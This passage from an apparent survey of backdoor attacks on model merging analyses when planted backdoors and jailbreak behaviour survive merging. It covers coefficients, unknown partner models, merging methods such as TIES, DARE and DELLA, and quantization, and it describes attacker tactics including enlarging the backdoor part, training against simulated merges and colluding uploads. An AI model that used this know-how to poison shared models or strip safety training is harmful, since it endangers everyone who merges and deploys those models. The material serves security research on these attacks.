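Yuan and colleagues varied the attacker's share of a three-model merge and split the rest equally between the partners. When the share was low, both the backdoor and the attacker's advertised skill were weak. The backdoor's success rate was still high at 0.2, below the 0.33 of an equal split. Above 0.33, performance on the partners' tasks began to fall. The attack had already doubled the size of its backdoor part, so the result at 0.2 shows what is possible with enlargement and is weak evidence about an ordinary backdoor. The partners' coefficients also rose whenever the attacker's fell, so the low end of the sweep was harder on the attack than lowering the attacker's coefficient alone would have been.

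*RogueMerge* tests the attacker's coefficient and the partners' coefficients separately. The first test varied the attacker's coefficient from 0.25 to 0.4 and held the partners' fixed. The attack succeeded slightly less often at lower values, and a larger coefficient helped most on attack inputs that resembled the attacker's training examples. The second test held the attacker's coefficient fixed and drew the partners' at random from set ranges. With partners between 0.2 and 0.4, the backdoor's success rate stayed at 99% or above. With partners between 0.4 and 0.5, it fell to 85.5%, and the jailbreaking rate was four points below its level at the default setting. So even if an attacker guesses their own coefficient correctly, the attack can still weaken if whoever merges the models gives the partners more weight. Those heavier weights also reduced the merged model's average usefulness by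 a few points.

*RogueMerge* tests no coefficient below 0.25, which is what each model gets when four are averaged. Averaging five gives 0.2. Five models is within the range that *RogueMerge* treats as common practice, and its own jailbreaking tests combine five. The paper's reason for stopping at 0.25 is that a coefficient as small as 0.1 is rarely adopted, because the model would then contribute too little to its own task. That is plausible for 0.1, since simple averaging would require ten models to reach it, and someone who wants a model's Japanese or mathematics skills has little reason to give it so little weight. But this reason doesn't rule out values between 0.1 and 0.25.

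How serious the gap is depends on how often people average models trained for different tasks. *BadMerging* leaves simple averaging out of its multi-task tests because it performs poorly there, and describes it as better suited to combining models for the same task. Small coefficients are routine in that setting. As more models trained on one task were averaged, the success rate of ordinary backdoors quickly dropped to zero, while that of the two-ended attack stayed above 90%. Adding models changed both the number of partners and the coefficient, so the experiment cannot separate their effects on the decline.

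Yin and colleagues averaged models for different tasks. Their merges contained six models, which puts the attacker's coefficient at about 0.17, and LoBAM's on-task success was between 96% and 99% in three different groups of tasks. An image backdoor can therefore survive at a coefficient well below 0.25 if the attacker has enlarged it enough. Yuan and colleagues' result at 0.2 suggests that backdoors in language models can also survive below 0.25, at least on classification tasks with a fixed target output. It is not known whether the *RogueMerge* attack would work at 0.2. The gentle slope between 0.4 and 0.25 is only weak evidence that it would, because the margin in the worked example also declines gently and steadily, yet the backdoor fails abruptly for any one picture when the margin crosses zero.

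### When coefficients differ by layer

When AdaMerging learns its coefficients layer by layer, the attacker has a whole list of numbers to guess. Knowing the average would not settle the matter. Suppose the model in the worked example has two layers, and the first carries most of the backdoor:

margin = −2 + 4 × (first layer's coefficient) + 1 × (second layer's coefficient)

With both coefficients at 0.5, the margin is 0.5 and the backdoor works. The margin rises to 1.4 with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2, but falls to −0.4 when they are swapped, and the backdoor then fails even though the coefficients still average 0.5. Real layers feed into one another, so their effects do not simply add up.

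A uniform enlargement cannot correct for this, because it strengthens every layer by the same factor. The two-ended design has a similar weakness in principle. It makes the trigger work when the coefficients are all 0 or all 1, but ignores combinations in which some layers have 0 and others have 1. With twelve layers, there are 4,094 such combinations. In practice, the *BadMerging* attack still reached 99.48% on-task and 95.03% off-task success under AdaMerging's layer-by-layer coefficients. The learned coefficients may stay away from combinations where the trigger would fail, or the backdoor may be spread so evenly over the layers that the combination hardly matters.

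LoBAM was less steady, with on-task success of about 99% under task arithmetic but 74% to 86% under AdaMerging across the three groups of tasks. Yin and colleagues describe AdaMerging as learning one coefficient per model, so differences between layers may not explain the drop. When the clean partner models were also fine-tuned with LoRA, success returned to 98% or more. How other people fine-tune their models may therefore affect how large a coefficient AdaMerging gives the attacker's model.

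Some methods vary the strength of the merge within a layer. With activation-informed merging at a coefficient of 0.3 and ω at 0.4, weights on a layer's most responsive channel receive only 0.12 of the attacker's change, close to the coefficient of 0.1 that *RogueMerge* excludes as rare. The *RogueMerge* backdoor still succeeded at least 99% of the time under that method. But the attacker's change is reduced that much only on the most responsive channels, so the test is much milder than a coefficient of 0.12 throughout the model.

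## When the other models are unknown

An attacker who guessed every merging coefficient correctly would still not know what the partners' task vectors add to the merge. Papers that propose attacks mostly argue that the partners have little effect on the backdoor. Experiments with image models largely support that conclusion, although the usual argument for it has a gap.

### The argument from right angles

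The *BadMerging* attack uses the base model as a stand-in for the merge of the clean partners. Zhang and colleagues justify this by arguing that the partners barely affect the attacker's task, because task vectors from different tasks have an average cosine similarity of 0.042.

*RogueMerge* makes the same case for language models. The average cosine similarity between attack vectors and clean task vectors was −0.01 for backdoors and 0.006 for jailbreaking. Yuan and colleagues rely on earlier work for the claim that their backdoor vector is orthogonal to the vectors of their own stand-in tasks, and they assume the same holds for unseen partners.

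Other researchers find similar angles. *DivMerge* (2025), which proposes a merging method, reports cosines near zero among language tasks and interprets them as a sign of little interference. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds cosines near zero in models trained by reinforcement learning.

A small cosine between the attacker's vector and the partners' vectors is a weak guarantee. It shows only that the partners' vectors don't point directly along or against the attacker's, and almost any two unrelated directions are close to right angles in a space with millions of dimensions. According to *RogueMerge*, LoRA fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model involves about 60 million weights. Two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.0001.

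Cosine similarity also does not measure length. Suppose the attacker and five partners have task vectors of equal length, all at right angles to one another, and the person merging the models gives each a coefficient of 0.3. By Pythagoras, the partners' combined change is √5, or about 2.2, times as long as the attacker's. Whether the backdoor survives depends on how much of that larger change affects the model's behavior on inputs with the trigger.

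### Why a small angle can hide a large effect

Even in a linear model, the angle between two task vectors does not determine how merging them affects behaviour. Suppose a model has two weights and scores the attacker's target class by multiplying each weight by one feature of the picture and adding the results. The attacker's task vector is (2, 0) and a partner's is (0, −2), so they are at right angles. If a picture with the trigger has the features (1, 1), the attacker's vector raises the score by 2 and the partner's lowers it by 2, which cancels the backdoor. On a picture with the features (1, 0), the partner's vector does not change the score.

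The angle has to take the inputs into account. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) derives a measure of angle that depends on the task, and shows that the ordinary angle is the right one only if that measure treats all directions in weight space alike. Real networks are also nonlinear, so a partner's effect can depend on which other vectors are in the merge.

The argument needs a property that *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) calls weight disentanglement, which means that each task vector changes the model's outputs only on inputs from its own task. The paper found that CLIP comes close to this in a small region around the base weights. That helps the attacker, because the usual small coefficients keep a merge near the base. But it protects a backdoor from the partners only on the attacker's own task. When the attacker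 targets a partner's task, the partner's vector is supposed to change the outputs on images with the trigger.

Researchers disagree about how well the cosines between task vectors predict the quality of a merge. *Multi-Task Model Merging via Adaptive Weight Disentanglement* (2024) varied the cosines between the vectors of eight image tasks while keeping each vector good at its own task, and the merged model improved as the cosines fell. This is good evidence that large cosines harm a merge, but it doesn't show that small ones are safe. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this result with a report that cosines correlate only weakly with the gains from merging. Two vectors can have a small overall cosine and still overlap heavily in their strongest directions, where interference concentrates.

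Two other papers also separate the size of an overlap from its effect. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) traces interference to a term that is small in every layer but harmful because of its direction. *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (2026) proves that if two abilities interfere when measured by their effect on behaviour, projecting onto orthogonal directions cannot remove the conflict without distorting or discarding at least one of them. For two abilities of unit size with an interference of 0.2, a method that distorts each by at most 5% leaves an interference of at least 0.0975.

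Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured interference in the model's outputs instead of its weights. They added two task vectors to a language model at many pairs of coefficients and recorded the scores it gave to each possible next token. They compared these with a prediction that simply adds up what each vector does alone:

predicted scores = scores with vector A + scores with vector B − base model's scores

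They measured interference as the gap between the prediction and the merged model, divided by the merged model's distance from the base. They scaled all the vectors to the same length so that length could not explain differences in interference. A code vector interfered more with a safety vector than with a mathematics vector, by 6.0 percentage points on prompts about code and 7.6 on general instructions. On mathematics prompts, the difference was 0.1 points.

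The difference also depended on the prompt format. It was 6.9 points on a public set of code prompts, 0.3 when Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts into the template used in fine-tuning, and 12.5 in a chat template not used in fine-tuning. None of these models had a backdoor, but the results suggest that an attacker who tests a few merges with one prompt format could miss interference that appears with another.

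### What knowing the partners is worth

Not knowing the partner models reduced the *BadMerging* attacker's success only slightly in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. When they gave the attacker the partners' real task vectors, success rose by less than two percentage points, both on-task and off-task.

This is much better evidence than the cosines, because it measures whether the attack works. But it covers only the default setting of six image tasks, task arithmetic and one CLIP model. On the largest CLIP model, the off-task attack succeeded only 88.35% of the time under task arithmetic, so knowing the partners could help an attacker more there.

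In tests of the trigger alone, a patch found on the base model transferred well to the merge of clean partners for the on-task attack, but much less well for the off-task attack, which makes the model label other cars as an Acura RL. Across four merging methods, the on-task patch worked at least 95.88% of the time and the off-task patch between 48.76% and 64.12%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker transfer to the partner model trained to recognise cars. That fits the disentanglement argument, but the attacker also had only five pictures of the target class, which may have made the patch worse. Backdoor training then compensates for most of the patch's weakness. An attack that relied on the patch alone would be weakened far more by a wrong guess about the partners.

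The attacker knows only one class in the partner's task, but not knowing the others did little to reduce the attack's success when they were unrelated. Zhang and colleagues built four new tasks that combined "Acura RL" with classes drawn at random from the other datasets, and the same malicious model succeeded on 95.77% to 97.55% of pictures. Success was lower with similar classes, falling to 86.82% when the target was the Acura Integra Type R, another car model in the car dataset. They attribute the larger variation in off-task results to the small number of example pictures and the close resemblance between cars.

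### More partners and different partners

Because task arithmetic keeps the coefficient at 0.3, *BadMerging* can add partners without shrinking the attacker's contribution, which separates interference from dilution:

| Models merged | Tasks of the added partners | On-task success (%) | Off-task success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | cars | 100 | 97.22 |
| 4 | scenes, satellite images | 99.89 | 97.29 |
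| 6 | traffic signs, pets | 98.14 | 96.28 |
| 8 | two sets of everyday objects and animals | 92.52 | 93.78 |

On-task failures rose from 1.86% with six models to 7.48% with eight. One explanation is that the small effects of many partners add up and push more pictures past the point where the backdoor fails, like the threshold in the worked example on coefficients.

The kind of partner may matter as much as the number. The last two partners were trained on STL10 and ImageNet100, whose classes resemble those of CIFAR100, the attacker's task, much more than cars or satellite images do. A partner trained on similar objects can better resist a patch on them. This would also explain why the on-task attack lost more than the off-task attack, whose target was a car.

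Zhang and colleagues also merged six models in three combinations, with on-task success of 98.14%, 99.48% and 96.28%. The lowest figure came from the only combination that included STL10. This fits the same explanation, but three combinations are too few to establish it. Off-task success, averaged over the partners' tasks, was between 97.5% and 99.7%.

For language models, Yuan and colleagues varied the number of merged tasks from two to six, and their attack succeeded 100% of the time at every number. They describe the attacker's share as shrinking as the number grows, so the attack withstood both dilution and interference. However, because the success rate never fell, the test was too easy to show how much each extra partner weakened the backdoor. The target output was the single word "merging". Success declined with longer targets, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to partners trained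 to give one-word labels. These partners make the merged model stop early, cutting off the attacker's text. Partners can therefore weaken an attack through a general effect on output length that is unrelated to the trigger.

Yuan and colleagues also tested how many datasets the attacker needs to imitate unknown partners. With one stand-in dataset, the backdoor worked on about 87% of inputs, and with four it worked on all of them. Ordinary accuracy on one partner's task was 84.6% in a clean merge. It fell to 69.8% with one stand-in dataset but stayed at 84.6% with four. An attacker who prepares for too narrow a range of partners may therefore damage the merged model enough for whoever merges the models to notice. Each dataset contributed the same number of examples, so the improvement could come from more data as well as more variety.

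Jailbreaking was more sensitive to the number of partners. In *RogueMerge*, the jailbreak success rate fell as more tasks were merged, from 88% to 69.8% at the default of four tasks and 63.8% at five. The paper describes the decline as dilution of each model's influence, though interference may also have contributed.

*RogueMerge* found that changing the combination of tasks made almost no difference. The default merge combined models for instruction following, mathematics, multilingual questions and medicine. One alternative replaced the mathematics model with a coding model, and the other replaced the medicine model with a coding model. Each test changed only one partner and kept the other two, so it covers a mild case of unknown partners.

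### Partners that other people trained

Of these three papers, only Yuan and colleagues' includes tests with models released by other developers. They merged a malicious model with two public mathematics models built on Llama-3.1-8B, one of them from NVIDIA. The backdoor worked on 81.2% of inputs from a sentence-comparison task and 76.8% of school mathematics problems, compared with 100% in the main experiment under task arithmetic.

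The drop of about 20 points is the largest that Yuan and colleagues report from a change of partners, but it has several possible causes. The base model was a different version of Llama, and both partners specialised in mathematics. The partners' weights had probably also moved further from the base model's. Yuan and colleagues trained their own partners on 500 examples each, while one of the public models used 50,000, judging by its name. Longer training tends to produce a longer task vector, which can interfere more even when the angle between the vectors is the same.

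The attack did better when the attacker's own task was mathematics and the only partner was a public coding model, succeeding on 97.4% of mathematics problems and 93.0% of programming problems. The attacker's model normally has a larger share of the merge with one partner than with two, so this result doesn't show that coding models interfere less than mathematics models.

A partner could also carry its own backdoor. Yuan and colleagues tested two malicious uploads with different triggers and reported six success rates between 71.6% and 85.4%. All six are identical to accuracy figures from a test of a defence elsewhere in the same paper. This looks like a copying error, so it is unclear how well two backdoors coexist.

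### Partners trained on the attacker's own inputs

When people merge several models trained for the same task to get a better one, the task vectors point in similar directions instead of being nearly orthogonal. Every partner has also learned to classify the images the attacker wants misclassified. In *BadMerging*, the attacker therefore fine-tunes a clean model on the task and searches for the patch on that stand-in instead of the base model. The attack's success rate stayed above 90% with both simple averaging and RegMean.

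Same-task partners are easier to imitate in one respect, because the attacker already has data for the task. But the attacker has to choose the stand-in before uploading. The results above 90% come from an attacker who expected same-task partners, and the results in the table above come from one who expected different tasks. Neither set covers an attacker who expected the wrong kind of merge.

Safety-trained partners pose a similar problem for jailbreaking, since they have learned to refuse the requests that the attacker wants the merged model to answer. *RogueMerge* included one in its jailbreaking tests to make them harder. Without an attack, the merged model complied with 3% of harmful prompts like those in the attacker's data and 18.3% of harmful ones from other sources. With the malicious model in the merge, these rates rose to 76% and 67.7%.

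One malicious contributor can therefore outweigh a safety-trained one. The tests do not show how much the safety model reduced the attack's success, because they include no matching merge without it. The standard backdoor tests did not include the safety model, so its effect on backdoors is also unknown.

Zhu and colleagues' work suggests that safety models should be tested separately as merge partners. Before training models for summarisation and translation, they predicted that each would interfere more with safety or instruction-following models than with mathematics models, and all eight comparisons matched the prediction. *RogueMerge* also acknowledges that a safety model's interference may exceed the limit its attack assumes, and relies on training against worst-case interference to cover the excess.

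### Partners built on another checkpoint

A partner can also come from a different base model than the attacker expects. In the *RogueMerge* test with partners built from a further pre-trained version of LLaMA-3, backdoor success fell by 15 points, while jailbreaking success rose slightly.

With 400 attack prompts per attack, the difference in jailbreaking could be due to chance, but the backdoor's loss is too large for that. *RogueMerge* attributes the contrast to the backdoor's greater sensitivity to changes in the weights. The backdoor must produce one exact output, whereas a jailbreak can succeed with many harmful answers.

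A mismatch of this kind can undermine the right-angle argument, because the partners' task vectors may no longer be independent. If whoever merges the models subtracts the original base from three such partners, each task vector contains the same extra pre-training. These shared changes add up in full instead of combining by Pythagoras, as unrelated changes do. With a coefficient of 0.3 for each partner, the merged model contains 0.9 times the shared change but only 0.3 times each partner's own fine-tuning.

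### What the partner sets leave out

The tests cover few tasks and mostly use models that the researchers trained themselves. All the partners in *BadMerging* come from thirteen image datasets and one fine-tuning procedure. *RogueMerge* used six tasks and trained each model with LoRA on 20,000 examples. Apart from the three public models, Yuan and colleagues mostly used small text-classification tasks.

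This uniformity probably makes the partners more predictable than those on a public platform. Yin and colleagues' results for LoBAM support this, since the attack's success under AdaMerging changed when the partners were fine-tuned with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. Public models also differ in how long their developers trained them and on what data. A sample that reflected how people choose models to merge could therefore give lower success rates, as the two public mathematics models did, or more varied ones.

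The partners in these tests also share little history beyond the base model. On a public platform, two partners may both descend from the same popular fine-tuned model, or one may be a merge that contains the other. Their common part would then enter the merge more than once, as the extra pre-training can in a checkpoint mismatch. The single mismatch test in *RogueMerge* is the closest any of the three papers comes to testing this.

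## When the merging method is unknown

Someone merging public models could use any of the nine methods described earlier, or a mixture of several. Nearly all of these methods multiply the attacker's change to each weight by some number and add the result to the base. An unknown method therefore acts largely as an unknown coefficient, which may differ between layers or even between individual weights.

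### Methods as coefficients

*BadMerging* expresses every method it tests as a weighted sum of task vectors, with one coefficient per model or one per layer of each model. Extending this to one coefficient per weight also covers methods that drop or trim entries. The table below gives the factor applied to the attacker's change at one weight when the person merging the models sets a coefficient of 0.3. It assumes that TIES and DELLA sum the surviving entries, as the *BadMerging* formula for TIES does.

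| Method | Effective coefficient at one weight |
|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 0.3 |
| AIM, with ω at 0.4 | 0.12 to 0.3, depending on the channel |
| TIES; Model Breadcrumbs | 0 or 0.3 |
| DARE, with a drop rate of 0.9 | 0 or 3 |
| DELLA, with an average drop rate of 0.7 and a spread of 0.2 | 0, or 0.75 to 1.5 |
| AdaMerging | a learned number in place of 0.3, often one per layer |
| RegMean | no single number, because a matrix mixes changes within a layer |

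DARE's values still average 0.3, because only a tenth of the weights get a value of 3 and the rest get 0. The more weights carry the backdoor, the more closely its strength follows that average. In the earlier worked example with twofold enlargement, the attacker's task vector adds 3 to the margin at a coefficient of 0.3, which leaves a margin of 1. If 10,000 weights contribute equally to those 3 points, DARE's random choices change the margin by only about 0.09 (one standard deviation), and the backdoor works in practically every merge. If only 100 weights carry it, the standard deviation is 0.9 and the backdoor fails in about 12% of merges. The merged model uses the same random draw for every input, so an unlucky draw could disable the backdoor on many inputs.

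*From Parameters to Feature Space* tracks an attack's success rate along a path of interpolated weights and takes the area under the curve, instead of testing a single point. But the path moves all the weights together, so it can't represent merging methods that treat some weights differently from others.

### Results by method

The next table gives attack success rates in per cent. Surgery is an add-on module that uses unlabelled data to correct the merged model's features, and Zhang and colleagues apply it on top of AdaMerging. The *BadMerging* results are for an attacker whose own task is CIFAR100, and the *Merge Hijacking* results are for Llama-3-8B. In the *RogueMerge* columns, the first number is for inputs like those the attacker trained on and the second is for other inputs.

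| Method | *BadMerging*, on-task | *BadMerging*, off-task | *Merge Hijacking*, range over three tasks | *RogueMerge*, backdoor | *RogueMerge*, jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 98.14 | 96.28 | 100 | 100 / 99 | 76 / 67.7 |
| TIES | 99.26 | 90.26 | – | 100 / 99.3 | 92 / 72.3 |
| RegMean | 96.71 | 89.21 | – | – | – |
| AdaMerging | 99.48 | 95.03 | – | – | – |
| AdaMerging with Surgery | 99.15 | 90.75 | – | – | – |
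| Model Breadcrumbs | – | – | 91.8–92.6 | 100 / 98.3 | 80 / 72.3 |
| DARE | – | – | 94.0–94.6 | 100 / 96.3 | 89 / 66.3 |
| DELLA | – | – | 95.4–96.8 | 100 / 100 | 54 / 61.3 |
| AIM | – | – | – | 100 / 99 | 87 / 71.7 |

No method in the table reduces a backdoor's success rate below 89%. The *RogueMerge* results are good evidence for treating methods as coefficients, because that attack is designed only for a plain weighted sum and still works under five other methods. However, the experiments used each method's recommended settings, and no attack was tested under all nine methods.

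An attack that fails under one merging method also tends to fail under others. In *BadMerging*, BadNets succeeded on 1.2% to 5% of pictures across five methods. Yuan and colleagues saw the same pattern with LoBAM on Llama-3-8B. Under all four of their merging methods, the attack almost always failed when the backdoor part was enlarged by a factor of 2 and always succeeded at a factor of 3.5, so the size of that part mattered far more than the method.

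The merging method matters more than the table suggests when an attack is close to its threshold. *RogueMerge* also tested LoBAM as a backdoor attack, and LoBAM's success on tasks other than the attacker's ranged from 25.3% under AIM to 73.7% under DELLA.

### Merges that stay close to the base

The two halves of the *BadMerging* attack, tested separately, respond to the method in opposite ways. These are the on-task success rates:

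| Version of the attack | Task arithmetic (%) | TIES (%) | RegMean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch that fools the base model, no backdoor training | 18.2 | 52.27 | 42.17 |
| Backdoor training on blends, ordinary patch | 21.76 | 5.24 | 2.9 |

Zhang and colleagues explain the first row by noting that TIES and RegMean produce merged models closer to the base model. The attacker fitted the patch to the base model's weaknesses, and more of them remain when the merge changes the base model less. A trained backdoor instead weakens as the merged model gets closer to the base model.

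A rough calculation shows how much the merged model's distance from the base can differ between methods. If six task vectors have equal length and are at right angles to one another, task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.3 moves the model 0.73 of one vector's length from the base. Simple averaging, which RegMean reduces to when the models' layer inputs are alike, moves it only 0.41 of that length. TIES shortens the sum of the task vectors by removing entries.

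*Backdoor Vectors* also finds that such patches still work in merges made entirely of clean models, where an ordinary fixed patch has no effect. A merging method that changes the base very little therefore does not protect against them.

The same trade-off probably explains why the full off-task attack did worse under TIES and RegMean (about 90%) than under task arithmetic. The off-task patch transfers less well to a merge of clean partners, so that attack relies more on its backdoor training.

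### Dropped entries and the DELLA exception

Treating a merging method as an average coefficient works less well when the method selects weight changes by size, because the backdoor may be mainly in the large or the small ones. The *Merge Hijacking* attack lost a few points under all three methods that drop changes, and the most under Model Breadcrumbs, the only one that removes the largest. This is consistent with the attack enlarging its backdoor part in advance, although the differences between the three methods are small.

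The biggest exception is jailbreaking under DELLA. On prompts like the attacker's own, the *RogueMerge* attack succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 76% under task arithmetic. *RogueMerge* attributes the gap to DELLA's sampling of entries by size within each row of weights, which discards components the attack relies on.

With 100 prompts per test, the gap is too large to come from the choice of prompts, but the explanation seems incomplete. The attack reached 92% under TIES, which also removes small entries, and 89% under DARE, which also drops entries at random. DELLA does not weaken attacks in general, since the LoBAM backdoor did better under it than under the other three main methods. The cause could be DELLA's particular combination of steps. It could also be a single unlucky draw, because *RogueMerge* reports one result per method and no spread over repeated merges.

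The safety-trained partner in the jailbreaking tests may explain some of the other differences. Without an attack, merged models complied with 18% to 27% of harmful prompts from other sources under task arithmetic, DELLA and DARE, and with 32% to 36% under Model Breadcrumbs, AIM and TIES. The attack was also least successful on these prompts under the first three methods. Some methods may preserve more of the partner's safety training, regardless of how they affect the attacker's task vector.

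DELLA is not quite the "sole exception" that *RogueMerge* calls it, because DARE also weakened system prompt extraction, in which the attacker wants the merged model to reveal its operator's hidden instructions. On instructions like those in the attacker's data, extraction worked 78% of the time under task arithmetic and 64% under DARE.

### Sign conflicts

Under TIES, the partners' task vectors affect which of the attacker's entries are kept. If the entries of all the task vectors are unrelated and follow the same bell curve, the sign TIES chooses matches the attacker's at 75% of weights with one partner and about 63% with five, before any trimming. It matches more often where the attacker's entry is large.

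When TIES elects the attacker's sign for a parameter, it deletes the partners' entries that have the opposite sign. This removes some of the interference that task arithmetic would have added, which could be one reason jailbreaking succeeded more often under TIES, but no experiment isolates the sign-election step.

### Coefficients fitted to data

When a method calculates coefficients from data, the attacker's coefficient depends partly on the attacker's own model. The merger's data normally contains no triggers, so the fitting doesn't select directly against the backdoor. In *RogueMerge*, merges under task arithmetic averaged 123% of the base model's performance when all the models were clean, and 128% to 133% when one was malicious. A method that chooses coefficients to improve ordinary performance could therefore give the malicious model more weight, though *RogueMerge* tests no method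 that learns coefficients this way.

Surgery changes the merged model's features after the weighted sum, so its effect goes beyond the choice of coefficients. Adding Surgery to AdaMerging reduced the on-task success of the patch without backdoor training from 23.22% to 11.47%, and its off-task success from 37.21% to 29.43%. The full attack lost about four points off-task and barely changed on-task. Surgery therefore weakens attacks that have little margin but does not stop a strong one.

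### Settings within a method

Knowing the merging method can help an attacker less than knowing its settings. Li and colleagues tested TrojanMerge, which hides its attack in two colluding models, under task arithmetic, DARE, TIES and KnOTS. KnOTS uses a matrix decomposition to align the task vectors before another method merges them. At the most harmful settings they found, the merged models gave harmful responses to an average of 73.6% to 79.4% of harmful prompts across three model families, depending on the method.

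Changing the settings made a much bigger difference. On Llama 3, the rate was about 80% at DARE's most harmful drop rate but 14.2% when DARE dropped 80% of entries. On Mistral, the rate stayed above 63% at every drop rate tested. Under TIES, the Llama 3 rate rose from 56.0% when the merger kept the largest 10% of entries to 88.1% when the merger kept half.

TrojanMerge may be unusually sensitive to random dropping because its two halves have to combine. At a drop rate of 80%, the entries for a given weight survive in both halves only 4% of the time. An attack contained in one model doesn't have this problem, so the 14.2% is weak evidence about how *RogueMerge* or *Merge Hijacking* would do at the same drop rate.

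### Recipes that the attack papers did not test

*BadMerging*, *Merge Hijacking* and *RogueMerge* leave out several ways of combining models. How well their backdoors would survive these methods is unknown, but we can work out what would change for the attacker.

**Spherical interpolation** combines two models along an arc instead of a straight line. Applied to task vectors A and B at an angle Ω, it gives:

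merged task vector = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] × A + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] × B

Halfway through a spherical interpolation (t = 0.5), two task vectors at right angles each get a coefficient of 0.71. If the merger interpolates the full weights instead, each coefficient is close to 0.5, because fine-tuning changes so little that the two models are almost parallel. Both values are well above 0.3, and in the original worked example even an ordinary backdoor would survive, with a margin of about 1.5 at 0.71 and 0.5 at 0.5. Halfway merges may therefore be easier for the attacker than task arithmetic, although the partner's coefficient rises too.

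**Layer stacking** builds a model from whole layers of different models, sometimes making it deeper than the originals. The attacker's coefficient is 1 in layers from the attacker's model and 0 elsewhere. In the earlier two-layer example, the margin is 2 if the merger takes only the first layer from the attacker and −1 if the merger takes only the second. In a real model, layers would also receive inputs from layers they never trained with, which could disrupt the backdoor or the whole model.

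The nearest evidence comes from *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025), which combines modules from different models in a pattern chosen by evolutionary search. Merging two text classifiers with different backdoors this way gave an attack success rate of 22.0%, compared with 31.9% for averaging their weights. But this is a defence tested on ordinary backdoors, and someone who stacks layers for performance would choose them differently.

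**Mixture-of-experts merges** do not add the task vectors together. *RouteMark* (2025), a paper on tracing ownership of merged models, describes a design that keeps each model's changes as a separate expert. A router selects which experts handle each input, so the attacker's coefficient depends on the input. It could be close to 1 on the attacker's own task, where even an ordinary backdoor might work. An off-task attack would be harder, because the router would have to send a partner's inputs to the attacker's expert. *BadMoE* (2025) studies triggers that exploit routing in mixture-of-experts language models, but not in merges.

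**Evolutionary search** tries many recipes and keeps those that score best. According to *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025), earlier versions divide the weights into fixed groups, such as layers, and search for a mixing coefficient for each group. Its own method also moves the boundaries between groups. *Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library that combines such searches with existing merging methods on modest hardware. The attacker then faces layer-specific coefficients, as with AdaMerging, but these could differ more from one another. The search would also tend to favour uploads that perform well on the merger's chosen tests.

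When merges are chained, their coefficients multiply. If someone averages the attacker's model with one other, and then averages the result with a clean model, the attacker's coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Another round brings it to 0.125, below any coefficient *RogueMerge* tested. The dilution stops if the other model in a later round descends from the same upload. For example, averaging two models that each contain a quarter of the attacker's task vector leaves a quarter in the result.

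### Fine-tuning and quantization after the merge

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a merged model on 100 clean examples from each of its three tasks, then pruned a fifth of the weights in every layer. The backdoor still worked on every triggered input after both steps. This result favors the attacker, but 300 examples is very little training, and the attack started at 100% success, so the backdoor could have weakened without lowering that rate. The fine-tuning test in *RogueMerge* doesn't show whether a backdoor would survive more training after the merge, because it trains the attacker's model beforehand.

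Quantization is another untested step. It saves memory by rounding each weight to the nearest of a small set of values, so that weights can be stored with fewer bits. Suppose those values are 0.012 apart and the attacker's change at a weight is 0.002, the upper end of what Yu and colleagues usually found. A merging coefficient of 0.3 shrinks the change to 0.0006, a twentieth of the gap between values. At about 19 weights in 20, rounding then gives the same result with or without the change, and at the other one the change shifts the rounded weight by the full 0.012.

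This resembles DARE with a drop rate of 95%, although the rounding isn't random. If the comparison holds, a backdoor spread across many weights could survive quantization, while one that depends on a few small changes might not.

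## Training against simulated merges

*From Parameters to Feature Space* notes that the *BadMerging* attack already trains for a wide range of merging coefficients. The attack uses only the base model as a stand-in for the partners. *RogueMerge* includes the coefficient and the partners in one training objective, so the attacker optimises the task vector for both the merged model and the uploaded model.

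### Averaging over possible merges

The starting point is the expected attack loss, which is the average loss over all the merges that might happen:

minimise over Δ: average over c and ε of L(θ + cΔ + ε)

Here θ is the base model's weights, Δ is the attacker's task vector and c is its merging coefficient. The partners' combined change to the weights is ε, the sum of each partner's coefficient times its task vector. L is the attack loss, which is low when the model gives the attacker's chosen answers to the attack inputs. An ordinary backdoor attack minimises L only at c = 1 and ε = 0, which is the uploaded model. Because the formula distinguishes the merged model from the upload, an attacker can also aim for a backdoor that appears only after merging, as *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) shows.

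Averaging over unknown conditions is an older idea, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) called expectation over transformation in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. To make objects that fool image classifiers, they optimised each object's surface pattern for its average effect over a chosen distribution of viewpoints, lighting and camera noise. Although the distribution only approximated real conditions, a classifier labelled their 3D-printed turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photos and their baseball as an espresso in 59. Wider distributions generally required larger changes to the object, and an attacker who prepares for more kinds of merge probably needs larger changes too.

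*Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack on federated learning that anticipates other participants' updates. The backdoors took effect quickly and persisted through several rounds of those updates.

Averaging works well for the coefficient because it is a single number and a few dozen samples cover its range. Simulating the coefficient alone can be effective. *MergePrint* (Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues, 2024) trains a fingerprint into a model, which is a secret input and response that let the owner show that someone has reused the model. It simulates the merge by scaling down the owner's task vector, without any partners. In task arithmetic merges of three models, two of them with fingerprints, one fingerprint appeared in 93% of responses when its model had a coefficient of 0.1, and the other appeared in every response when its model had the same coefficient.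 However, a fingerprint is an easier case than a backdoor, because it has to work on only one input, which the owner also optimises, while a backdoor has to work whatever text surrounds the trigger.

### Random and worst-case changes

The partners' change is much harder to average over, because it has as many entries as the model has trainable weights. A small example shows what random sampling can miss. Suppose a model has two weights and the attacker has to choose between task vectors A and B. As in the earlier example, the backdoor works when its margin is positive. If the partners add (x, y) to the two weights, the margins in the merged model are:

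margin with A = 3 − 8x

margin with B = 2 − 2x

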